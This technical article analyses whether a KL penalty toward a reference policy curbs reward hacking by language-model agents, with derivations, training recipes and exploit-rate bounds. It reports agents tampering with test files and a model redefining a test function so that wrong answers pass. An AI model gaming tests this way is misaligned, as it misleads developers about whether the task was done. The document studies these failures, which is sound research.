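# Whether KL regularization toward a reference policy limits exploits by language-model agents

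## The KL penalty, the reference policy and exploits by agents

KL regularization is a way to keep a language model close to a fixed earlier version of itself, called the reference policy, during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, which a program or a second model scores, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. KL regularization subtracts a penalty from the score, and the penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

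Researchers first used the KL penalty on models that wrote a melody, a sentence or a short summary. Many language models now work as agents that run commands, read the results and continue for dozens or hundreds of steps. People often credit the penalty with stopping models from gaming their scores, but whether it does so is less obvious for an agent than for a model that writes one paragraph.

### A coding agent and the tests that grade it

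A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and samples the next token from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, and an agent's tool calls are also strings of tokens.

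Suppose a coding agent receives a program with a function that miscounts the days between two dates in leap years. The agent can open and edit files and run the program's tests. A trajectory is one full run, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. When the run ends, a script executes the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

In one trajectory, the agent finds the leap-year error and corrects it. In another, it opens the test file and changes the expected answers to match the faulty function. Both trajectories earn a reward of 1. The developers wanted a working function, but they compute a proxy reward, a number that stands in for that goal. Behaviour that earns the proxy reward without doing the intended task is called an exploit, or reward hack.

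Real training setups look much like this. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes building tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models from repairs that programmers submitted on GitHub. The reward depends on whether a test script passes, and a task qualifies only if the script fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code. This check establishes that the script can distinguish the bug from its official fix, but not how an agent came to pass it.

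When the team reviewed one model's training runs, 3.7% involved tampering with the tests and 8.3% tampering with the machinery that runs them. These runs passed 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, against 60% overall, perhaps because the model tampered on tasks it was failing anyway. The team had also already closed some of the easier loopholes. Runs that fetched an existing solution from elsewhere passed 72% of the time. Finished commercial products behave this way too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in an environment where they could easily write the test answers into the program or edit the test files, and observed explicit reward hacking by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

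### KL divergence, in nats

Write $\pi$ for the trained policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy. The KL divergence from the first to the second is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy compares how likely each output is under the two policies. It is the logarithm of the trained policy's probability divided by the reference's, averaged over the outputs the trained policy produces. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. An output that is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference counts as one nat in the average each time it occurs.

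Suppose that at some point in the run the agent's next word can only be "open" or "search", and the reference gives them 90% and 10%. If training moves the policy to 50% each, the divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Averaging over the reference's outputs instead of the trained policy's gives 0.37 nats for the same pair. The penalty on language models uses the divergence from trained policy to reference, so it penalizes a policy much more for always producing a rare output than for never producing it. Here the reference rarely writes "search". A policy that never writes it, and always writes "open", incurs a penalty of only $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.11 nats, while a policy that always writes "search" incurs $\ln(1/0.1)$, about 2.3 nats. Lambert's textbook chapter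 *Regularization* likewise notes that the penalty is large where the new model puts substantial probability on something unlikely under the reference.

If the reference policy gave "search" a probability of exactly zero, any use of it by the trained policy would make the divergence infinite, so the penalty would effectively prohibit it. This rarely happens, because the standard output layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero. In practice, the penalty is therefore finite, though it can be large.

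The same definition applies to longer outputs. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the log-ratio for the whole text is the sum of the log-ratios at each token. Per-token KL is the divergence at a single token, or its average over tokens. Trajectory KL is the expected sum of the log-ratios over a whole run.

### What the training maximises

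Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, give the standard objective in compact form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, such as the bug report, $y$ is the model's output and $r$ is the proxy reward. The first term pushes the policy toward outputs that score well. The second pulls it back toward the reference, which is usually the model as it was after supervised training on example answers and before reinforcement learning. The penalty therefore starts at zero and grows only as training moves the policy away from the reference.

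The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily divergence from the reference policy is weighted against reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, ten nats of divergence cancel one unit of reward. With $\beta = 0$, only the reward counts, and with a very large $\beta$, the policy stays very close to the reference. In between, the best possible policy is the reference reweighted toward high-reward outputs.

Lambert explains that the usual way to compute the KL penalty is to sample an output from the policy being trained and take the difference between the log-probabilities that this policy and the reference policy assign to its tokens. This avoids summing over every possible text.

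Neither the reward nor the KL penalty encodes what the developers intended. Repairing the code and tampering with the test file both earn a reward of 1, so only the KL penalty can favour one over the other. It favours the repair only to the extent that the reference policy is less likely to tamper with the test file than to repair the code.

### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy. The researchers trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note and kept a frozen copy as the reference. They then used reinforcement learning to make the network follow some rules of composition, such as staying in key, resolving leaps and not repeating a note too often.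 They regarded the rules as an incomplete measure of a good melody and wanted the network to draw the rest from the songs.

A network trained only on the rules lost what it had learned from the songs. The frozen copy gave that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 available actions would produce. Networks trained with the reference kept more of what they had learned, and listeners preferred their melodies to those of the original network.

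In the paper's other experiment, the network wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the reward favoured valid, drug-like molecules that chemists could easily make. The network could exploit this reward by writing the one-letter molecule "N" repeatedly, or an unrealistically long chain of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues dealt with these exploits by adding terms to the reward. Even then, the final network, which was trained with the reference policy, favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. They attributed this partly to the high probability that the pretrained network already gave carbon. A penalty for departing from that network would do little to discourage carbon.

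*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the KL penalty to pretrained language models. The OpenAI team trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise articles. In most experiments the reward came from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of several texts people will prefer. In a test that used an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, they also trained the model without the penalty. In the published samples, that model continued every opening with the same nonsense, ending in "easily easily easily!", and the classifier scored such output as 99.97% positive.

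Runs with the same KL coefficient $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference policy. Some experiments therefore used a target divergence, such as 10 nats for a cheerful continuation of about 24 tokens. A controller raised $\beta$ when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same formula to larger models, with a supervised summarisation model as the reference. Between them the two OpenAI papers give three reasons for the penalty:

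- It keeps the text fluent and on topic, which the reward may not check.
- It keeps training stable, in the sense that the policy goes on exploring varied outputs and does not collapse onto a single one.
- It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge, where its scores are accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues tested that last reason. They trained policies against one reward model with different values of $\beta$ and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. In this setting, a large enough $\beta$ limits the exploitation of a faulty reward because it keeps the policy from optimising to the point where the reward model's errors dominate.

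An episode in the earlier paper is less encouraging. A bug reversed the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place. Human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the opening. The text was readable English, and Ziegler and colleagues call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

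The other episode involved no bug. Their summarising models learned to copy even with the penalty switched on, and 98% of the sentences in their summaries of news articles came whole from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time, and the researchers suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, so training only had to make copying more frequent. This is arguably not an exploit, since the copied summaries were more accurate (29 out of 30, against 6 out of 30 for the model before training). But it shows how far a policy can change its behaviour under the penalty when the reference policy already shows the new behaviour.

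The three reasons do not apply equally well to the coding agent. Gibberish does not pass tests, so the reward already enforces some fluency. Collapse is still a danger, although Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that many developers now train agents without the penalty. The argument about reward accuracy fits less well, because a test suite has no training data to stay near. The suite is more or less accurate when the agent leaves the tests alone and useless when the agent rewrites them. Staying close to the reference policy therefore keeps the reward accurate only if the reference policy itself seldom changes the tests.

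### The hope that human-like means safe

Besides keeping text readable, the KL penalty may protect against exploits. A model trained on human writing gives most of its probability to things a person might plausibly do. Given a broken date function, for example, it mostly tries to fix the function. A strategy no human would think of has a tiny probability under such a reference policy, so a policy can use it regularly only with a large KL divergence from the reference, which the penalty discourages. If this is right, developers do not need to foresee every bizarre way of satisfying the tests.

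A question on the forum LessWrong, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, uses an old thought experiment to illustrate a version of the hope that KL regularization limits exploits. Someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building, and the device gets her out by blowing up the building. The post suggests that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found solutions of this sort and that language models seldom do. One possible reason is that newer training algorithms limit how far the probabilities of actions can shift. A model rewarded for bringing the mother out gently through the front door will generally not use explosives unless something similar has worked for it before.

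The author cautions that a lower propensity for exploits may still be above zero, and that the real aim is to hold steady the distribution of outcomes rather than of actions. The author also allows that scale or the imitation of humans may instead explain the change. Several of the algorithms the post lists limit only the change in a single update, and many small updates can add up to a large change. A penalty toward a fixed reference policy, by contrast, measures the total change from that reference.

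One replier to the post is much more sceptical, and argues that the penalty works sentence by sentence. It keeps the model from producing gibberish and, if strong enough, forces natural-sounding English, but it does little to regulate long-term plans. According to the replier, the model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" whose natural conclusion is a blatant reward hack. Neither side offers an experiment, and they disagree partly about whether the probability of each sentence or the probability of the whole plan matters.

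The KL penalty can limit exploits by agents only if limiting token probabilities also limits what an agent does over many tool calls, which it does not necessarily do. The penalty adds up small differences over thousands of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with cheating, while the harm in the date-function example comes from a single edit to one file. Each token of that edit may be fairly likely under the reference policy, especially once the agent has written a paragraph explaining that the expected values seem to be out of date.

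For the KL penalty to limit exploits, the reference policy also has to be safe to stay close to. Few people would consider blowing up the building, but programmers are familiar with changing a test until it passes. They do it, complain about it and explain it to one another, and language models learn partly from what they write. How much the penalty protects against tampering therefore depends on how likely tampering already is under the reference policy.

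## How the penalty is used in training agents today

Many teams that publish their methods now train agents without a KL penalty. Some of the others apply it weakly, or in a form that does not have the effect the formula suggests.

### From a finished run to a penalty

Suppose the coding agent has finished a run on the leap-year bug. The training program passes the trajectory through both the trained policy and the reference policy, and records the log-probability that each gives to every token. The code Lambert prints does this in a few lines. The reference policy only scores what the trained policy wrote.

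The training program computes the penalty only over tokens the agent wrote. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), a method for training agents that make videos, computes its loss only over these tokens. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, likewise excludes whatever the environment returns. This is mathematically correct. A test runner gives the same reply to the same command whichever policy sent it, so the reply's tokens would cancel out of the log-ratio. But it also means the penalty for a command that overwrites the test file depends only on the command's few tokens, whatever the command does to the file.

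The log-ratios can enter training through the reward or through the loss, the quantity that the training software minimises directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way of putting them in the reward, in which each token carries its own small penalty and the task score comes at the end. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind most of the recipes below, puts the penalty in the loss. It samples several trajectories for the same task and gives each an advantage, which measures how far its score is above or below the group's average. Training makes tokens from above-average trajectories more likely, and the penalty is a separate term in the loss.

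Standard GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one trajectory in sixteen passes the tests, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so dividing by it makes the passing trajectory's advantage about four times as large, while $\beta$ stays the same. *Agents-K1* (2026), which trains a model to extract facts from text, uses this division. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a formula that only subtracts the average. The same $\beta$ in two reports can therefore stand for penalties of quite different strength.

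### Two estimators, and what their gradients do

For the sampled token at position $t$, write $u_t$ for the reference policy's probability divided by the trained policy's. The two common estimators of the divergence are

$$\mathrm{K1}_t = -\ln u_t, \qquad \mathrm{K3}_t = u_t - 1 - \ln u_t .$$

In the earlier example, the reference gives "open" 90% and "search" 10%, and the trained policy gives each 50%. K1 is −0.59 when the agent writes "open" and 1.61 when it writes "search". K3 is 0.21 for "open" and 0.81 for "search". Both estimators average 0.51 nats, the true divergence, but K3 is never negative and varies less, so developers often prefer it.

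An estimator of the KL divergence can be correct on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. The average divergence depends on both the value computed for each token and how often the policy produces that token. When the estimate is part of the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in the value. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for each combination of estimator and placement, and trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

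| Estimator and place | Gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable, best accuracy |
| K1 in the loss | Averages zero | Unstable at several values of $\beta$, otherwise like no penalty |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, lower accuracy than K1 in the reward |

Using K1 in the loss is the most extreme case. The code includes a KL penalty and logs a KL value, but on average the penalty does not pull the policy toward the reference.

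K3 in the loss matters more in practice because it is GRPO's version. Shah and colleagues note that its gradient at each token is that of the KL divergence in the opposite order, from the reference to the trained policy. The order makes a large difference for exploits. If the reference gives some decisive token a probability of one in a million and training raises it to one half, the divergence from the trained policy to the reference at that token is about 6.2 nats. In the opposite order it is 0.69 nats, and it would be the same if the reference probability were one in a billion. The divergence in the opposite order becomes large only when the policy almost stops doing what the reference does. So GRPO's usual penalty should be better at keeping the honest repair from disappearing than at keeping a rare exploit from becoming common. This is an inference from the formula, since Shah and colleagues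 measured accuracy on mathematics and science questions, not cheating.

Another problem arises when the sampled trajectories come from a slightly older version of the policy, as they usually do in large training runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, show that GRPO's penalty then lacks a necessary weight, the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older one's. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by this ratio. Because the ratio depends on the current policy, differentiating it also captures the change in how often each token is sampled. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead uses the gradient of K2, half the squared log-ratio, which is unbiased when the samples come from the current policy.

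The ratio weighting corrects the penalty for each token, but Shah and colleagues point out that it does not correct it for the sequence as a whole. A token-level gradient compares the two policies at each point the agent reaches, but does not penalize an early choice for the later divergence it causes. Opening the test file is an ordinary step for a programmer, and only a sequence-level penalty would also discourage that step because of the unusual edits that follow.

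Readers therefore learn little from being told that a training run "has a KL constraint" unless they also know $\beta$, the estimator and its place in the objective. "Constraint" is also too strong, because a penalty sets no maximum on divergence. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) does set a divergence threshold of 0.01, measured on 170 reference examples, but the researchers check it after training, so exceeding it does not stop the run.

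### Which recipes keep it

Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularization in training from human feedback as of 2026. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that recent work with verifiable rewards, such as tests and checkable answers, has generally removed it. These secondary accounts can both be right because they describe different kinds of training, and agents are mostly trained with verifiable rewards.

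Much of the move away from the KL penalty goes back to *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that removed it. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the predecessor of *GLM-5*, excluded the penalty from reasoning training, and its published objective for web-search and coding agents has no KL term either. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open family of models, and *Planner-R1* (2025), which trains a planning agent, also omitted the penalty. By contrast, *AdaStep* (2026), a method for assigning credit to individual agent steps, keeps a penalty toward a fixed reference. Ackermann and colleagues report that the team behind the Kimi models also kept the penalty, to keep training stable.

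| Recipe | Date | What it trains | Penalty toward a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | Mathematical reasoning | None |
| *GLM-4.5* | August 2025 | Reasoning, search and coding agents | None in the reasoning or agent objective |
| *Planner-R1* | September 2025 | Planning agent | None |
| *Olmo 3* | December 2025 | Reasoning | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Reasoning and agents together | Yes, with a strength that varies by domain |
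| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Reasoning, search and coding agents | None in the reasoning or agent objective |
| *Agents-K1* | June 2026 | Information extraction | Yes, K3-style, in the loss |
| *VideoGen-Agent* | September 2026 | Video-making agent | In the formula, with a coefficient of 0 |
| *AdaStep* | October 2026 | Multi-step agents | Yes |
| *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* | October 2026 | Cooperating agents | Only on tokens with zero advantage |

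The last row describes an unusual compromise in which the penalty applies only where the reward neither reinforces nor discourages a behaviour. The penalty therefore does not oppose exploits that the reward reinforces. As a second safeguard, the researchers train the model to keep imitating its original answers to general prompts, but those prompts exclude the multi-agent tasks.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* is the strongest evidence that the penalty is still used in large-scale training of agents. It reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics, but it does not give the values for agent tasks. Before its final round of reinforcement learning, the model also learned from the outputs of specialist models, including agentic ones. If the reference was the model at the start of that round, as is usual, it already reflected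 a good deal of earlier reinforcement learning.

The table covers only developers who publish their training methods. *DAPO*, published in March 2025, says that OpenAI concealed key details of how it trained its o1 reasoning model. These open reports don't show whether the strongest closed models of late 2026 were trained with a KL penalty.

### Why teams drop it

The simplest reason for dropping the penalty is speed. *GLM-5* removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". In a small experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a model with half a billion parameters, trained on school mathematics with a rule-based reward, reached 52.1% accuracy without regularization and 44.2% with a KL penalty. For a model three times the size, the gap was only half a percentage point.

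*DAPO* argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length ends up far from where it began. Its model went from nearly 0% to 50% on a mathematics competition. This is a fair argument about capability, but it does not distinguish new reasoning from new ways of passing a test.

Both reasons depend on the belief that a rule-based reward needs less protection than a learned one. *DAPO* checks final answers because policies often exploit reward models. That is sensible in its setting, because the team rewrote its problems so that every answer is an integer, and a model that only writes text has few ways to make a wrong integer match the right one.

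The belief does not hold for the coding agent, which is rewarded for passing a test script on a machine where it can run commands. The Qwen team's agents sometimes passed by tampering with such scripts. Simpler rules can also be exploited. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for using tools as well as for correct answers, and caps the tool bonus so that the model cannot collect it by calling tools pointlessly. *GLM-5* uses an agent to refine many of its terminal tasks to make them robust against exploits and shortcuts, so its developers evidently think tests can be exploited too. This protection is in the task rather than the training objective, so it works only to the extent that someone foresees the exploit.

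### Clipping limits each update, not the total

Training recipes without a KL penalty usually still use clipping, and descriptions of training sometimes treat the two as interchangeable. Clipping compares the current policy with the policy that generated the latest batch of trajectories. If a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, the software stops pushing it further up on that batch. The software then samples a new batch from the updated policy and uses that policy for the next comparison.

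Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in one round, but it doesn't measure how far the model has moved from its starting point, so a large change can build up over many rounds. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with a probability of 1%, which can rise to about 1.2% in one round. If the token earns a high reward every time, it can pass 50% after 22 rounds at that rate. A token that starts at one in a million needs 72 rounds, although the agent would first have to sample it. *DAPO* raised the limit on growth from 20% to 28% per round to help unlikely tokens grow, which cuts the 72 rounds to 54. *Olmo 3* trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750 steps and later continued the same run to 2,300.

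The terms "KL penalty" and $\beta$ do not always refer to regularization toward a reference policy. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains an agent to find its way around code repositories, includes a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, but the penalty measures divergence from the previous policy, so it limits the size of each policy update, as clipping does. *GLM-5* reports $\beta = 2$, but this is a cut-off for discrepancies between its training and text-generating software and doesn't involve a reference policy. *AdaStep* distinguishes the previous policy from the reference policy, refreshing the previous policy before each round of sampling while the reference stays fixed.

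### When the reference moves

Some recipes keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues do this at a fixed interval of training steps. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero, and the policy can begin moving away again. Zhang and colleagues update their reference periodically so that the policy can move substantially away from the initial checkpoint.

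The effect on the total is easy to calculate for an idealised case. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. If that policy becomes the next reference, the following round multiplies by the same factor again. After $i$ rounds,

$$\pi_i(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{i\,r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

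which is the best policy for a single penalty of strength $\beta/i$ toward the original reference. Ackermann and colleagues derive this result, and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) arrives at the same weakening of the penalty from round to round.

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and an agent always fails a task unless it uses an exploit, which has odds of 1 to 10,000 under the original reference. A reward of 1 for the exploit multiplies those odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, in each round. The exploit is still rare after one round but more than twice as likely as failure after five, although no single round moved far from its own reference. Real training does not reach the optimum in every round, and Ackermann and colleagues found that resets behave differently from lowering $\beta$, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

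The reference can also change without a formal reset. Lambert notes that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference. *GLM-4.5* alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on the improved model's own outputs, and each new round starts from the result. *GLM-5* ends with a stage that pulls the model back toward checkpoints from earlier stages, using a log-ratio much like K1 in the reward. This recovers skills that later training had eroded, but several of those checkpoints were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. If one of them had learned to tamper with tests, staying close to it would preserve that behavior.

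## What an exploit costs over a whole run

Suppose a team keeps the KL penalty, never replaces the reference policy and computes the gradient correctly for whole trajectories. Exploiting at a given rate then requires a minimum total KL divergence, measured in nats, that depends only on that rate and the rate at which the reference policy already exploits. The penalty therefore limits agents less in long runs, because any allowance of divergence per token adds up over the run while the minimum stays the same.

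### From tokens to trajectories

Part of a trajectory comes from the agent, one token at a time, and the rest comes from the environment, such as the output of each command. Write $a_t$ for the agent's $t$-th token and $h_t$ for everything in the run before it. Write $o_k$ for the environment's $k$-th reply and $g_k$ for everything before that reply. For a given prompt, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ under policy $\pi$ is

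$$P_\pi(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\;\prod_k E(o_k \mid g_k),$$

where $E$ stands for the environment's probabilities. As before, the environment's replies cancel from the ratio:

$$\ln\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Trajectory KL is the average of this log-ratio over the trained policy's own runs. At any point in a run, averaging one term over the tokens the policy might write next gives the per-token KL at that point. Trajectory KL is therefore the expected sum of the per-token divergences:

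$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The environment adds no divergence of its own, but it affects which histories the agent encounters and therefore which per-token divergences contribute to the total.

In the leap-year bug example, treat each of the agent's decisions as a single token. Suppose the reference policy opens the test file in 30% of its runs and, when it does, changes the expected answers 1% of the time, so it tampers in 0.3% of runs overall. The trained policy opens the file in half its runs and always changes the answers when it does. The decision to open the file contributes 0.09 nats. The decision to change the answers contributes $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, but only half the runs open the file, so it adds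 2.3 on average. The trajectory KL is 2.39 nats.

### The least an exploit can cost

It is possible to put a floor under this figure without looking at individual tokens. Sort complete trajectories into exploits and everything else. Let $q$ be the probability that the reference policy exploits and $p$ the probability that the trained policy does. The probability of any one exploiting trajectory is the probability of exploiting at all, times the probability of that trajectory among the exploits. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the trajectory KL splits into three parts:

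$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) = d(p,q) + p\,K_{\text{exploit}} + (1-p)\,K_{\text{other}},$$

$$d(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

$K_{\text{exploit}}$ is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over runs that exploit, and $K_{\text{other}}$ is the divergence between their distributions over the remaining runs. Neither can be negative, so the trajectory KL is at least $d(p,q)$. A policy reaches this minimum if it changes only how often it exploits and keeps the reference's distribution within each group of runs.

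In the example, $d(0.5, 0.003)$ is 2.21 nats, which is 0.18 less than the trained policy's actual divergence. The difference comes from honest runs, where the reference policy opens the test file about 30% of the time, usually just to read it, and the trained policy no longer opens it.

A policy that always exploits has a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/q)$ from the reference policy, where $q$ is the probability that the reference exploits in any way during a run. This minimum is 4.6 nats if the reference exploits once in a hundred runs and 13.8 nats if it does so once in a million. Making exploits ten times rarer under the reference adds only 2.3 nats. If the reference has a thousand different ways to cheat, each with a probability of one in a million, $q$ is about one in a thousand.

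An agent cannot always reach the minimum KL divergence, $d(p,q)$. Suppose a flaky test fails at random and the reference policy tampers mostly after a failure. To reach the minimum, the agent would have to change only the frequency of tampering, which would require making the test fail more often. It cannot do that, so its KL divergence from the reference policy must be somewhat more than $d(p,q)$. This problem does not arise when the model writes one answer and the tests run afterwards.

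### A model that learned to overwrite its tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) study a task of this kind in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also describes it. They train the small model Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the answer. If the model defines its own `run_tests()` in the answer, that definition replaces the real one, and the answer passes even if it does not solve the puzzle. The prompt does not tell the model that this is possible.

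In the first version of the experiment, from December 2025, the untrained model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four training steps at 256 answers per step. The exploit became dominant after 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, 79% of answers on separate test problems were exploits, and another 14% solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway. Some replacement functions returned without testing anything. Others printed results without checking them, or contained wrong tests that matched the model's wrong solution.

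Counting exploits and attempts together, the rate went from 0.09% to about 93%. The minimum cost of that change is

$$0.93\ln\frac{0.93}{0.0009} + 0.07\ln\frac{0.07}{0.9991} \approx 6.3 \text{ nats}.$$

The rates are averages over many problems, but the bound applies to averages too. If the reference policy's rate varies between problems, the true KL divergence can be higher than the bound but not lower.

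The model could write up to 1,536 tokens, and 6.3 nats spread over an answer of that length is about 0.004 nats per token. Over a 300-token answer, it is about 0.02. An engineer watching the average per-token KL during training could easily overlook either figure, even though the model has gone from almost never cheating to almost always trying to. Most of the divergence is probably concentrated in a few tokens near the point where the model starts to define the function, which can't be seen from the average.

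The 2026 experiments, which use the same model, learning rate and batch size, set $\beta$ to 0.001. At that strength, the penalty for 6.3 nats is 0.0063 points of reward, while passing the tests earns 3 points. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, passing and failing answers still differ by about 2 or more, so the penalty remains tiny beside the reward. Unsurprisingly, all the runs on the standard problems, which had no other safeguard, learned to exploit. We can learn little from these runs about what a strong penalty would do.

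### Longer runs loosen the limit

A team might instead cap the trajectory KL at some total $B$. The event bound gives a simple limit on how often the policy can exploit under such a cap. In $d(p,q)$, the terms $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ are never below $-\ln 2$, and the term in $1/(1-q)$ is never negative. It follows that $B \ge p\ln(1/q) - \ln 2$, or

$$p \le \frac{B + \ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}.$$

If the reference policy commits an exploit once in a million runs, then with $B = 1$ nat the trained policy can commit it in at most about 12% of runs (solving for $p$ exactly gives 9.5%). This is protection, though perhaps less than one would expect from so tight a cap, since 12% is 120,000 times the reference policy's rate.

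For long runs, people more often think about the average KL divergence per token. If that average stays constant, the total grows with the length of the run. An average of 0.001 nats per token is a quarter of the LeetCode model's figure, and the table shows what it allows.

| Tokens the agent writes | Total KL | Highest exploit rate, $q$ = 1 in a million | Highest exploit rate, $q$ = 0.09% |
|---|---|---|---|
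| 1,000 | 1 nat | 12% | 24% |
| 5,000 | 5 nats | 41% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 10 nats | 77% | No limit |
| 20,000 | 20 nats | No limit | No limit |

The limit on the one-in-a-million exploit disappears at about 13,800 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, the policy can commit the exploit in every run and still have 6 nats left for other changes.

A longer run can make an exploit either less or more likely under the reference policy. Some exploits take more steps in a long run, each of them unlikely, which lowers $q$. If tampering requires three separate decisions and the reference makes each with a probability of 1%, always tampering requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. But many exploits need only one edit, and a long run gives the agent many chances to make it. If the reference has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering at each of 100 tool calls, $q$ is about one in ten thousand, and always tampering requires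 only 9.2 nats, compared with 13.8 for a run with a single call.

A tighter per-token limit would restore the protection, but it would also leave less room for legitimate learning. Keeping the total below 13.8 nats over 20,000 tokens would require an average under 0.0007 nats per token, and that would have to cover every improvement in how the agent reads code, plans and debugs. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats for a 24-token continuation, or about 0.4 nats per token.

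### The best policy under the penalty

Standard training has a penalty instead of a cap. Its optimum is the tilted policy, the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the proof takes one line. For a given prompt, let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all outputs, and let $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big] = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

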